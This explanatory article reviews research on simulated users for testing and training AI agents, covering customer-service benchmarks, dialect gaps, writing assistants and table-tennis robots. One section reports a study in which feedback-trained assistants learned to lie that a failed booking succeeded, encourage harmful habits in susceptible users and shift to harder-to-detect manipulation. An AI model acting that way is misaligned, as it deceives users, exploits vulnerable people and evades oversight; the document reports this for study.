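The bands prevent errors from cancelling out. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. With simulated users, the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, but with people it succeeds on 70% and 50%. Its average is 60% in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.20 because the success rates differ by 20 percentage points in each band.

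For the last component, a language model fills in the same survey as the participants about the same conversations. The researchers rescale every answer to run from 0 to 1 and take the average difference from the human answers. They subtract both errors from 1, multiply by 100, and average all six components to get the User-Sim Index. GPT-5.1 has a calibration error of 0.172, which becomes 82.8, so its index is

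(47.3 + 77.4 + 73.3 + 88.1 + 82.8 + 72.1) / 6 = 73.5.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0, while the groups of people score 92.7 when compared with one another. The human score may be somewhat too high, because it includes a score of 97.4 for agreement on ratings. On a three-point scale, people would have to give identical answers about 95% of the time to reach 97.4, which seems unlikely for separate conversations. The rating score may instead compare group averages, which agree more easily. But even if it were 75, the overall human score would still be about 89.

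An equally weighted average can also give very different simulators nearly the same index. Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o score 71.1 and 71.2, but Qwen3-235B is 29 points better on communication style and GPT-4o is 16 points better on reactions to errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the fourth-lowest index, 60.3, but its calibration error of 0.081 is as low as that between groups of people, so it might be a good choice for someone who only wants to predict an agent's success rate. The weights of individual features are also somewhat arbitrary. Communication style has eight features and reactions to errors have three, so accusing the agent counts nearly three times as much as being polite.

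### Why agents succeed more often with simulated customers

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Success rates were higher with most of the general models as simulated users than with people. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which the customer volunteers everything the agent needs and stays patient when the agent makes mistakes. This is plausible because hiding 40% of a simulated customer's sentences lowered an agent's success by about 13 points in an experiment described earlier.

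The published scores show little sign that simulators that behave more like people also produce more accurate success rates, as they should if this were the main reason. Among the 27 general models, the mean calibration error is 0.12 for the 14 with the highest average behaviour scores and 0.14 for the other 13, or 0.12 without GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far worse than the rest. The index may measure features that make little difference to the agent, such as how often a customer uses dashes.

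The four fine-tuned simulators produced lower success rates than people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions rather than to more realistic behaviour. Some participants may have had the same difficulty, since they also had to follow instructions about somebody else's order.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues offer some evidence for this in *Lost in Simulation* (2026). They read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, from tasks of similar difficulty. The user alone was responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Real customers can also be unclear or change their minds, but they know what they ordered without looking it up in a set of instructions. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore come from the role-playing, and customers with problems of their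 own might do better than the participants.

Real customers may also be less patient, because they have something at stake. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to filter out conversations in which participants played their role badly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had found acceptable. If it tends to reject people who are terse or confused, the remaining participants are easier to deal with than typical customers.

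### The automatic reward and people's judgement

The success rates come from τ-bench's automatic check of the final database, which hardly matches the participants' own judgments. Of the conversations that failed the check, participants considered 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Cramér's V between the check and their judgments was 0.168, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Participants' ratings of efficiency, smoothness and the other qualities in the survey were almost the same whether or not the conversation had passed.

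One reason is that the check passes correct refusals as well as completed requests. In 81% of the conversations where participants said that the shop's or airline's policy had prevented what they wanted, the agent still passed. Participants can also be wrong, for example if they don't notice that the agent sent a refund to the wrong card. Later audits also found mistakes in τ-bench's tasks and rewards. The disagreement therefore doesn't show whether the check or the participants are right. But the difference between 63.6% and 77.8% is in how often the agent left the database correct, which may not correspond to a difference in how many customers were satisfied.

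Having a language model rate the conversations doesn't replace asking the participants. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human than participants did, by 1.11 points on a three-point scale, or 55% of the range. It was also more positive about using the agent again, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, but it rated task success slightly lower than participants did.

### Errors that depend on the task and the speaker

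Seshadri and colleagues had about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Each person did four of 18 tasks.

Before the human study, the agent attempted all 115 shop tasks with four simulators. It succeeded in 67.0% of them when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could mistake this difference of almost 9 points for an improvement in the agent. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing the customer, but it may also have seen the tasks in its training data, since it is newer than the benchmark.

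To choose the 18 tasks, the researchers ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked three tasks that had never succeeded, three that had succeeded once, and so on up to five out of five, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50% by design. The average with participants in the United States was close to that, at 45.2%, but the rates for some groups of tasks differed much more. Tasks that had never succeeded with simulated users succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while those that had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The calibration error was 15.1 percentage points.

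Part of that error comes from how they chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵), so some of the tasks in the 0% group probably failed every time by chance. When the researchers repeated the simulations with a less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks changed groups. Chance can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, though, because results in the middle of the range are about as likely to be too low as too high.

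The agent's success also depended on who was talking to it:

| Participants in the United States | Success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The simulated average of 50% is almost exactly right for the first group and 10.6 points too high for the second. The difference between the groups remained significant (p < 0.001) after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% compared with 33.4%), although the second figure comes from only 22 people.

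The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version, in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the other group. The two groups wrote messages of similar length and politeness. The study doesn't show that dialect itself caused the difference, because all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black and all the participants in the other group were White.

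Among participants aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria. The differences between countries weren't statistically significant.

Both studies found that simulated users are much more polite than people. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, polite expressions appeared in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of people's. But the simulated users' messages were about as long as people's, so the wordiness that Zhou and colleagues describe may depend on the model or its instructions.

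### Measuring whether simulators cover the variety of people

A simulator can match the average person and still leave out many kinds of people. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 simulators for this using 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat:

1. A language model works out what each real user wanted, and the simulator pursues the same goal with a new assistant.
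2. Another model describes how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they make requests, give background and respond to answers.
3. A program turns the descriptions into lists of numbers and sorts them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
4. The researchers compare the shares of real and simulated users in each cluster.

If P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of real and simulated users in cluster c, the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence is

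Σ P(c) · log(P(c) / Q(c)), summed over all clusters c.

The forward Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the distribution of real users' behaviour, P, with that of simulated users' behaviour, Q. It is large when the simulator rarely shows behaviour that is common among people. Suppose half of real users describe their request vaguely and half precisely, but only 10% of simulated users are vague. The divergence is then 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. Swapping P and Q gives the backward divergence, which is large when the simulator often does things that people seldom do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines both kinds of error by comparing each distribution with their average.

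To check the clusters, the team showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

Seven simulators appear both in this study and in the one by Zhou and colleagues. A higher index means closer to people, whereas a lower divergence does:

| Simulator | User-Sim Index, customer service | Jensen–Shannon divergence, coding | Jensen–Shannon divergence, writing |
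|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.8 | 0.343 | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.6 | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.2 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4 | 0.334 | 0.533 |
| UserLM-8b | 62.0 | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 46.9 | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| People compared with people | 92.7 | 0.028 | 0.020 |

The two simulators with the lowest index are the closest to people in coding conversations. The studies differ in their tasks and measures, and the table doesn't show which of these explains the discrepancy. Either way, good results in one setting are weak evidence that a simulator can be trusted in another. UserLM-8b's lead in writing may also be misleading, because the model was trained on WildChat and its training data may include some of the test conversations.

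Unlike the customer-service studies, this one used different assistants for the real and simulated users. The real users had talked to OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B. Real users might also behave differently with a newer assistant, so the divergences probably overstate how unrealistic the simulators are. The comparison between people doesn't have this problem, since both sets of conversations come from WildChat.

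Mehri and colleagues also found that mixing two simulators that behave differently can come closer to the range of real users than either does alone.

### Making simulators more like people

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person has had mixed results. In a test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after mistakes. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for humans. But the share of uncertain turns, which had been close to the human share at 7%, rose to 13%, and calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

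When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use fewer polite expressions, calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city from a participant's country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya.

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) bases the instructions on real users instead. Its 7,275 profiles come from more than 14,000 WildChat conversations. According to *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), each profile goes into the simulator's prompt and contains personal characteristics, instructions on how to behave and examples of what the user wrote. Across five kinds of behaviour, the profiles raised the rate at which simulators matched real users from 24.2% to 45.3%.

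With these simulators, agents' success on τ-bench fell by an average of 3.2 to 3.5%. Zhu and colleagues call this a realistic stress test, but results from the fine-tuned simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study show that a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. The profiles also come from people chatting with a general assistant, who may behave differently when they want a refund.

### Choosing between agents and training them

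The customer-service studies can't show whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as people do, because each study tested only one agent with people.

SimulatorArena, a 2025 benchmark by Yao Dou and colleagues, covers more assistants. According to Zhou and colleagues, it has 909 conversations about mathematics and writing with 18 assistants, and measures how well evaluations with simulated users correlate with human evaluations. Giving the simulators user profiles improved the correlation. For customer service, Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

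These experiments measure errors in evaluation, and none of them trained an agent with the simulated users. The error could be larger for an agent trained with them if it picked up habits that work only on the simulator. Training with an unrealistic user might also do no harm if the agent mostly learns how to use the shop's tools. Suh and colleagues did find that assistants turn out differently depending on which simulated user they train with.

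## Assistants trained with simulated users and tested with people

Researchers were already training spoken-dialogue systems with simulated callers in 2000, when Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert published a reinforcement learning method for dialogue strategies. Most systems of that decade chose from a short list of actions, such as asking for a destination or confirming a date. The simulated caller usually answered with similar coded actions instead of free text.

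In 2005, Jost Schatzmann and colleagues tested learned strategies with simulated callers that had not been used in training. A strategy trained with a crude caller could do well with that caller but fail with a more sophisticated one. Tests with people were more encouraging. In 2007, Schatzmann and colleagues trained a system with a simulated caller that worked through an agenda of things to say and ask, and people who used the system completed more than 90% of their tasks. In 2008, Verena Rieser and Oliver Lemon reported that users rated a system trained in simulation about 10% higher than one that imitated human operators. Its lead in reward, however, was smaller with these users than in simulation.

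The callers in such studies wanted simple things, like a cheap restaurant in the centre of town, so a simple simulation could cover most of what they did. Someone who wants help writing a story can react in many more ways. In 2026, Suh and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulated user matters for an assistant that helps with tasks like this, and had people judge the results.

### One training loop, four simulated users

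The training works as follows:

1. A language model reads a real conversation from WildChat and summarises what the user wanted, such as help with converting a website into a PDF.
2. A simulated user receives this intent and talks to the assistant for up to five exchanges. The assistant sees only the conversation.
3. Two other language models read the conversation and the intent, and each scores the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average is the reward.
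4. The program runs five conversations from each starting point and updates the assistant with GRPO.
5. The process repeats about 300 times, for a total of roughly 100,000 conversations.

The assistant starts as Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with three billion parameters. The judges, their instructions and the learning method stay the same in every run, and only the simulated user changes. All four versions come from the same model with 14 billion parameters:

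- The plain role-played user writes every message itself, with instructions not to give too much detail.
- The second version starts with the real user's first message and role-plays the rest.
- The third also receives a randomly chosen persona, such as someone who is impatient or types carelessly.
- The fine-tuned user also starts with the real first message, then writes the rest in the way it learned from WildChat.

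The plain role-played user is not fine-tuned and, unlike the fine-tuned one, invents its opening message. Suh and colleagues chose these two versions for their test with people.

### What people preferred

The team recruited 283 people online. Each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants, whose replies appeared side by side. At every turn, the participant picked the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply. Each conversation lasted at least five turns.

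| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plain role-played user v. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user v. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user v. trained with the plain role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Ties count as half a win. The last row is the most important because it compares the two trained assistants directly. In the first two rows, one assistant has a significant lead over the untrained model and the other doesn't, which is weaker evidence that the two assistants differ.

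The advantage is modest, as people still preferred the other assistant in more than four out of ten comparisons. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user as more personal and better at keeping track of the conversation, but some found its replies too long or too literary. They liked the thorough drafts of the assistant trained with the role-played user, but many found its writing stiff and thought it used too many bullet points.

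The side-by-side design disadvantages assistants that learned to plan ahead. If one assistant asks a useful question and the other writes a draft straight away, the participant may choose the draft. If the participant chooses the question, both assistants can use the answer. The study therefore measures the quality of single replies in a shared conversation and gives an assistant little credit for steering that conversation well.

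### How much the null result leaves open

The assistant trained with the role-played user could be slightly better than the untrained one, because the interval around its 50.6% win rate reaches 54.9%.

Suppose the true win rate is 55%. To have an 80% chance of telling this apart from 50% in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs about

(1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.55 · 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 780

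independent judgements. Suh and colleagues had at least 90 participants per comparison and at least five judgements from each, so at least 450 in total. Judgements by the same person about the same text also tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.1, five judgements per person increase the required number by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, to about 1,100 judgements from 220 people.

The width of the reported interval implies a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. A study with that precision would detect a true win rate of 55% about 65% of the time. It would be much more likely to miss a true rate of 53%.

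A small benefit would also fit the results on WildBench, which has 1,024 tasks from real WildChat conversations. The assistant writes the next reply, and three language models check it against a list of about 11 requirements. The assistant trained with the plain role-played user won 55.4% of comparisons with the untrained one (interval 52.7 to 58.1%). The two tests use different tasks and judges, but a true win rate of 53 or 54% would be compatible with both.

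### Testing each assistant with the other simulated users

Suh and colleagues also had each assistant talk to simulated users it hadn't trained with. The last row of the table gives results for a second fine-tuned user, trained on later WildChat conversations with newer assistants. Scores are out of 100, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with role-play and real openings | Trained with role-play, real openings and personas | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
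|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| With real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| With personas too | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

When tested with the plain role-played user, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user does as well as the one trained with the role-played user (88.7 and 88.5, a difference within the margin of error). Training with the fine-tuned user evidently prepares an assistant for the role-played one. The reverse doesn't hold, which explains the 9.6-point shortfall calculated in the first section.

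The paper suggests that such a table could serve as a practical substitute for testing with people. The table correctly predicts which of the two trained assistants people prefer. But with the fine-tuned user, it also puts the assistant trained with plain role-play 12 points ahead of the untrained one, while people showed no clear preference between those two. The scores come from the same judge models that provided the training reward, so all the trained assistants may have learned to write in a way that these models score highly. That would raise their scores with every simulated user without making them more useful to people.

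The team also compared how the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user and the one trained with role-play and real openings scored in conversations of different lengths. When a role-played user tested them, the difference between their scores stayed about the same however long the conversations were. When the fine-tuned user tested them, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, but the score of the one trained with role-play fell faster.

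Compounding errors would produce this pattern. But each point on the curve is an average over conversations of a given length, and the fine-tuned user decides when to stop. Long conversations may be the ones with difficult requests or dissatisfied users, and the assistants may differ most on those. In the study with people, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also tended to win more often in later turns, but the intervals for single turns are wide.

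### Real openings, personas and larger models

People compared only three assistants, so the evidence on the other simulated users comes from models acting as judges. These are the shares of WildBench requirements that each assistant met, with a standard error of about one percentage point:

| Training | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Plain role-played user | 53.6% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% |
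| Role-play with real openings and personas | 57.7% |
| The same, played by Qwen3-32B | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned user, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned user, 14 billion parameters | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned user, 32 billion parameters | 64.8% |
| Single replies in real conversations, without a simulated user | 61.0% |

The assistants that people compared are 7.9 points apart here, and real opening messages alone account for 3.0 of those points. People's preference for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user may therefore come partly from that user's more realistic opening messages. The rest would come from how the simulated user continues the conversation.

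Adding personas raised the score by another 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error. Personas helped slightly more in the results with simulated users, adding 2.1 points with each of the two fine-tuned users. Telling a simulated user to be impatient gives the assistant some practice with impatience, but the messages are still a language model's approximation of what an impatient person would write.

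Suh and colleagues conclude that larger models make fine-tuned users more useful but don't significantly help role-played ones. Their results support the claim about fine-tuned users, although the gain comes mainly from the step to 32 billion parameters. The claim about role-played users is less certain. An assistant trained with a role-played user based on Qwen3-32B won 53.3% of comparisons with one trained with the 14-billion version. The interval, 50.6 to 56.0%, just excludes a tie, so a larger model may help role-played users slightly. Even so, the assistant trained with the 14-billion fine-tuned user beat the one trained with the largest role-played user 57.4% of the time.

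The assistant in the last row of the table was trained without a simulated user. The team took real WildChat conversations, had the assistant write one reply at a time, and rewarded each reply separately. It did about as well on WildBench as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter user, so the simulated user may not be necessary. However, WildBench favours the single-reply method because it also tests single replies, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher in simulated conversations. The study with people didn't include the assistant trained on single replies, so it can't show that training on whole conversations works better with people.

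A preference for one small model's writing help may not carry over to larger assistants or other work. On WildBench, the choice of simulated user mattered most for creative writing, where the assistants that people compared scored 12.9 points apart. It made no significant difference for mathematics and programming. The human study therefore used the kind of task most likely to show a difference.

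The team also seems to have trained each assistant only once, so the intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Repeating the WildBench comparison with a model half the size ranked the assistants in the same order, which makes chance a less likely explanation. All the conversations were in English.

### Why CollabLLM could report gains with people

A year earlier, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant with a role-played user in *CollabLLM* and reported clear benefits for people. Suh's team adapted the instructions for its role-played users from *CollabLLM*.

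CollabLLM starts from Llama-3.1-8B. Whenever the assistant considers a reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation for up to two more turns. The program does this three times for each reply and averages the reward of the resulting conversations:

task score + interactivity score − min(λ · length, 1),

where the length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the price of that text. A clarifying question produces no draft, so a judge of single replies may rate it poorly. Here it earns a high reward if the user's answer leads to a better text afterwards.

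In the study with people, 201 participants each wrote a text with one assistant over at least eight turns, then rated the result from 1 to 10. The assistant was CollabLLM, the untrained model, or the untrained model with instructions to ask questions. Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM increased user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4%, compared with the untrained model.

The 17.6% appears to be the percentage-point difference between the 56.9% of participants who rated their text 9 or 10 with CollabLLM and the 39.3% who did so with the untrained model. These percentages match 33 of 58 people and 24 of 61. If those are the group sizes, the difference has a standard error of about 9 percentage points and is of borderline statistical significance. Participants also found CollabLLM more engaging, so the overall evidence still favours it, but less firmly than the headline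 figure suggests.

The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Participants who used CollabLLM rated a text after a whole conversation with one assistant, so they could benefit from its questions. In Suh's study, when one assistant asked a question, the competing assistant could use the answer too. In training, CollabLLM was rewarded specifically for interactivity and short conversations, whereas Suh's assistants were rewarded for helpfulness. An assistant may learn a useful habit from a good reward even if the simulated user isn't very realistic. CollabLLM was also a larger model and was trained with a different simulated user.

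Another possible reason is that the participants behaved somewhat like the simulated user. GPT-4o-mini, which played that user, had instructions to start with vague or incomplete requests. The participants wrote down their ideas beforehand but were asked to share them gradually in the chat. This leaves more for an assistant to find out by asking questions. Suh's team followed the same general protocol, so this may not explain why the results differ, but CollabLLM's advantage could be smaller with people who say everything at the start.

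Some evidence suggests that CollabLLM had learned to expect vague users. Wu and colleagues tested a version trained on programming tasks with questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. One participant in the writing study complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

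Neither study had people compare finished texts from CollabLLM with texts from a version trained with a fine-tuned simulated user and the same reward. That comparison would be needed to find out how much the simulated user matters.

### Simulated users that also give the reward

In the work described so far, one model plays the user and others judge the assistant. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) use one model for both roles. Before each message, their simulated user writes a hidden note with its thoughts about the assistant's last reply and a rating from 1 to 5. The rating can serve as the training reward.

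The model learned to write messages from those of real WildChat users. These users had left no notes on their thoughts, so Gemini 3.1 Pro read the conversations and wrote what each user might have been thinking. To check the simulated users against people, the team used conversations from SimulatorArena, whose human participants had rated their assistants. The simulated users' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for users role-played by models of the same sizes. This is an improvement, but the simulated ratings still differed a lot from people's.

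Naous and colleagues then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on WildBench. The model met 28.8% of the requirements before training, 39.8% after training with a role-played user and a separate judge, and 41.4% after training with the new simulated user, which provided its own ratings. The main advantage of the new simulated user is that it needs no separate judge, which reduced the computation by more than half.

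The kind of simulated user made much less difference here than in Suh's experiments, although the researchers describe the two sets of findings as consistent. With a separate judge and real opening messages in both cases, switching from a role-played to an ordinary fine-tuned user added 0.8 points, compared with 5.1 points for Suh's assistant of the same size. The two teams used simulated users of different sizes and gave rewards at different points, so the gap has several possible explanations. A language model judged these assistants, and no people tried them.

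### Assistants that learn to manipulate the simulated user

An assistant rewarded for a user's approval has an incentive to influence that approval by any means that work. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B, which had already had safety training. Simulated users rated its replies, and the team repeatedly trained it towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones.

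In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the problem, so it learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In another setting, users asked for support with harmful habits, and the assistant learned to encourage those habits.

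The team then made only some users in this second setting susceptible, using a language model to write backgrounds that portrayed them as gullible or overly dependent on the assistant. The other users were independent and preferred sound advice. Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving the others appropriate advice.

Training can lead an assistant to target susceptible users because the assistant can tell from the conversation which kind of user it is talking to. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement earns 1 point from them and nothing from anyone else, while sound advice does the reverse. An assistant that treats everyone alike does best by giving sound advice, which earns 0.98 on average. One that can tell the users apart can average 1 by giving encouragement only to the susceptible users, so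 training still pushes it towards targeting them.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding large amounts of ordinary safety training had little effect. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the assistant then stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk the user out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change in the manipulative models. A general benchmark like WildBench may therefore also miss behaviour that appears only with a few users.

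Later work has tried to use similar training to make assistants more honest. Naous and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which a separate judge model scored every turn to train the assistant to deceive less. If the judge doesn't share the simulated user's weaknesses, the assistant has one less reason to exploit them, although it can also learn to exploit the judge.

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, models learned to find and exploit a weakness that the researchers had given a small group of simulated users. The experiments don't show how many real people would reward such replies, or whether the same wording would work on them. Testing this directly would mean exposing vulnerable people to harmful advice. The closest evidence from people that the paper cites is a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback taught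 models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers to factual and programming questions were right.

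## Robots and vehicles trained among simulated people

Unlike a chatbot, a robot that learns in simulation can fail with people because the simulated physics is wrong. If a table tennis robot misses someone's serve, the simulator may have used the wrong friction for the paddle, or it may never have produced a serve like that one. D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, separate the problem of modelling how the robot, paddle and ball move from the problem of modelling which shots people play.

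### Telling the two gaps apart

Let J(s, s) be the robot's average score with simulated physics and simulated people, J(r, s) its score with real physics and simulated people, and J(r, r) its score when both are real. The total drop then splits like this:

J(s, s) − J(r, r) = [J(s, s) − J(r, s)] + [J(r, s) − J(r, r)]

The first bracket is the physics gap and the second is the people gap. To measure J(r, s), researchers need something in the real world that behaves like the simulated people, such as a ball-throwing machine in table tennis. Suppose the robot returns 90% of shots in simulation, 80% when a machine throws the same shots at the real robot, and 60% when the real robot plays against people. The physics gap is then 10 percentage points and the people gap is 20.

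Researchers can also do the reverse and play recorded human shots into the simulator. The two methods don't always agree. Suppose a simulator is accurate only for slow balls, and its simulated people only hit slow balls. Tests with the throwing machine would show no physics gap, so researchers would attribute the whole drop in performance with people to the people gap, even though inaccurate physics for fast balls caused part of it.

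A third option is to train with different models of people while keeping the robot and the simulated physics the same. If the robot repeatedly performs better after training with one model, the physics can't be the reason.

### Learning to rally with one person

Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022), in *i-Sim2Real*, used this third option with a robot arm that tries to keep a table tennis rally going for as long as possible. People hit the ball differently when a robot returns it, but the robot can't return it before it has learned how people hit. The team therefore started with a crude model and improved it in a loop:

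1. A person hits balls across the table while the robot does nothing. The team reduces these shots to 16 numbers, the lowest and highest values of the ball's starting position, its velocity and the place where it lands.
2. In simulation, the robot learns to return balls drawn at random from these ranges.
3. The real robot rallies with the same person and continues to learn as they play.
4. The team adds the person's new shots to the old ones, recalculates the 16 numbers and returns to step 2.

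The ranges changed a lot after the first round with the robot and much less after the second, so the team stopped after three rounds.

Five non-professional players each trained their own robot policy this way. Each also trained a comparison policy, which learned in simulation only once, with the crude first model, and then practised with the player for the same total time. The loop produced rallies of 22 hits on average and 150 at best. Its rallies were about 70% longer than the comparison policy's for the two beginners and 175% longer for the two intermediate players, but the comparison policy did far better with the one advanced player. Averaged over all five players, rallies were only about 9% longer with the loop, because the advanced player's long rallies weigh heavily in the average.

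To test whether the improved model of people was responsible, the team trained another policy that started with a late version of that model and skipped the earlier rounds. With only 35% of the real-world practice, this policy did about as well as the full-loop policy for beginners and intermediate players. Since all the policies trained in the same simulated physics, this is good evidence that much of the loop's benefit came from a more accurate model of the shots people hit.

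After each further round of training in simulation, a policy's rallies with the person were shorter at first, even though the model of the person had improved. Abeyruwan and colleagues suggest that the remaining physical differences between simulation and reality could explain this.

The advanced player's rallies show how the two gaps can combine. The robot's first return was fast and had topspin, the forward rotation that makes a ball dip and then kick off the table. The player answered with an even faster topspin shot, and the robot hit the ball past the end of the table. The simulator's physics left out spin. It also drew each ball independently, so a hard return from the robot never led to a harder shot from the simulated player.

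The loop also helped the robot rally with people it hadn't trained with. Two other players tried each policy without knowing which one it was. The loop policies kept about 70% of the rally length they had reached with their own trainers, and the comparison policies about 30%. Four of the five players were among the paper's authors, though. Each player also trained only one policy with each method, so chance may explain some of the differences.

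### Training on shots that people really played

Two years later, D'Ambrosio and colleagues, including many of the same researchers, built a robot for competitive matches. They replaced the 16 numbers with a collection of real recorded shots. The system picked a shot, changed it slightly and started the simulation from there. Drawing the 16 numbers separately, each from its own range, can produce a ball that no amateur would play, such as a very fast one that rises steeply with heavy backspin.

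The first 2,600 rally shots came from 40 minutes of human-versus-human play and 480 machine throws. The team then repeated the loop seven times over three months with more than 50 opponents, bringing the total to 14,200 shots. The robot was still improving when they stopped. Unlike its predecessor, this robot trained entirely in simulation, and people only supplied the shots and revealed which ones it couldn't return.

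The shots in such a collection depend on who happens to play. Fast balls made up 27% of the shots recorded in the first cycle but only 2 of 756 in the fourth. The researchers wanted to train a skill specifically for fast balls but couldn't, partly because they lacked data and partly because of the hardware.

During a match, the robot chooses among 17 skills, such as a safe backhand or a fast forehand, and increasingly chooses those whose returns have landed on the table against this opponent. If a forehand keeps missing, the robot uses it less, whether the simulator modelled the paddle inaccurately or the opponent plays unusual shots.

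In 2024, the robot won 13 of 29 matches against people it had never played. It beat all the beginners, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players and lost every match against the most advanced ones. These results don't show how much of the difference was due to speed and reach, and how much to unfamiliar shots.

### Ace and the professionals

Sony's robot Ace, presented in *Nature* in April 2026, plays at a much higher level. It learned its strokes entirely in simulation, with no further training on the real robot, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026). Sony AI's president, Michael Spranger, says there that the robot "plays against itself to improve". Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) describes the training differently, as practice on a distribution of shots. For the later matches, the team added shots from the robot's first official matches and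 from internal tests with professionals. This resembles DeepMind's loop, because the robot has to play stronger people before it can practise against shots like theirs.

Sony AI (2026) reports that Ace won three of its first five matches against elite players, who are not professionals but train about 20 hours a week. It lost to both professionals it met, though it took one game from one of them, as Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players* adds. Later matches went better:

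| Date | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Five elite players | Won 3 of 5 matches |
| April 2025 | Two professionals | Lost both matches |
| December 2025 | Two elite players, two professionals | Beat both elite players and one professional |
| February to April 2026 | Eight professionals with a current or recent ranking | Beat seven of them at least once |

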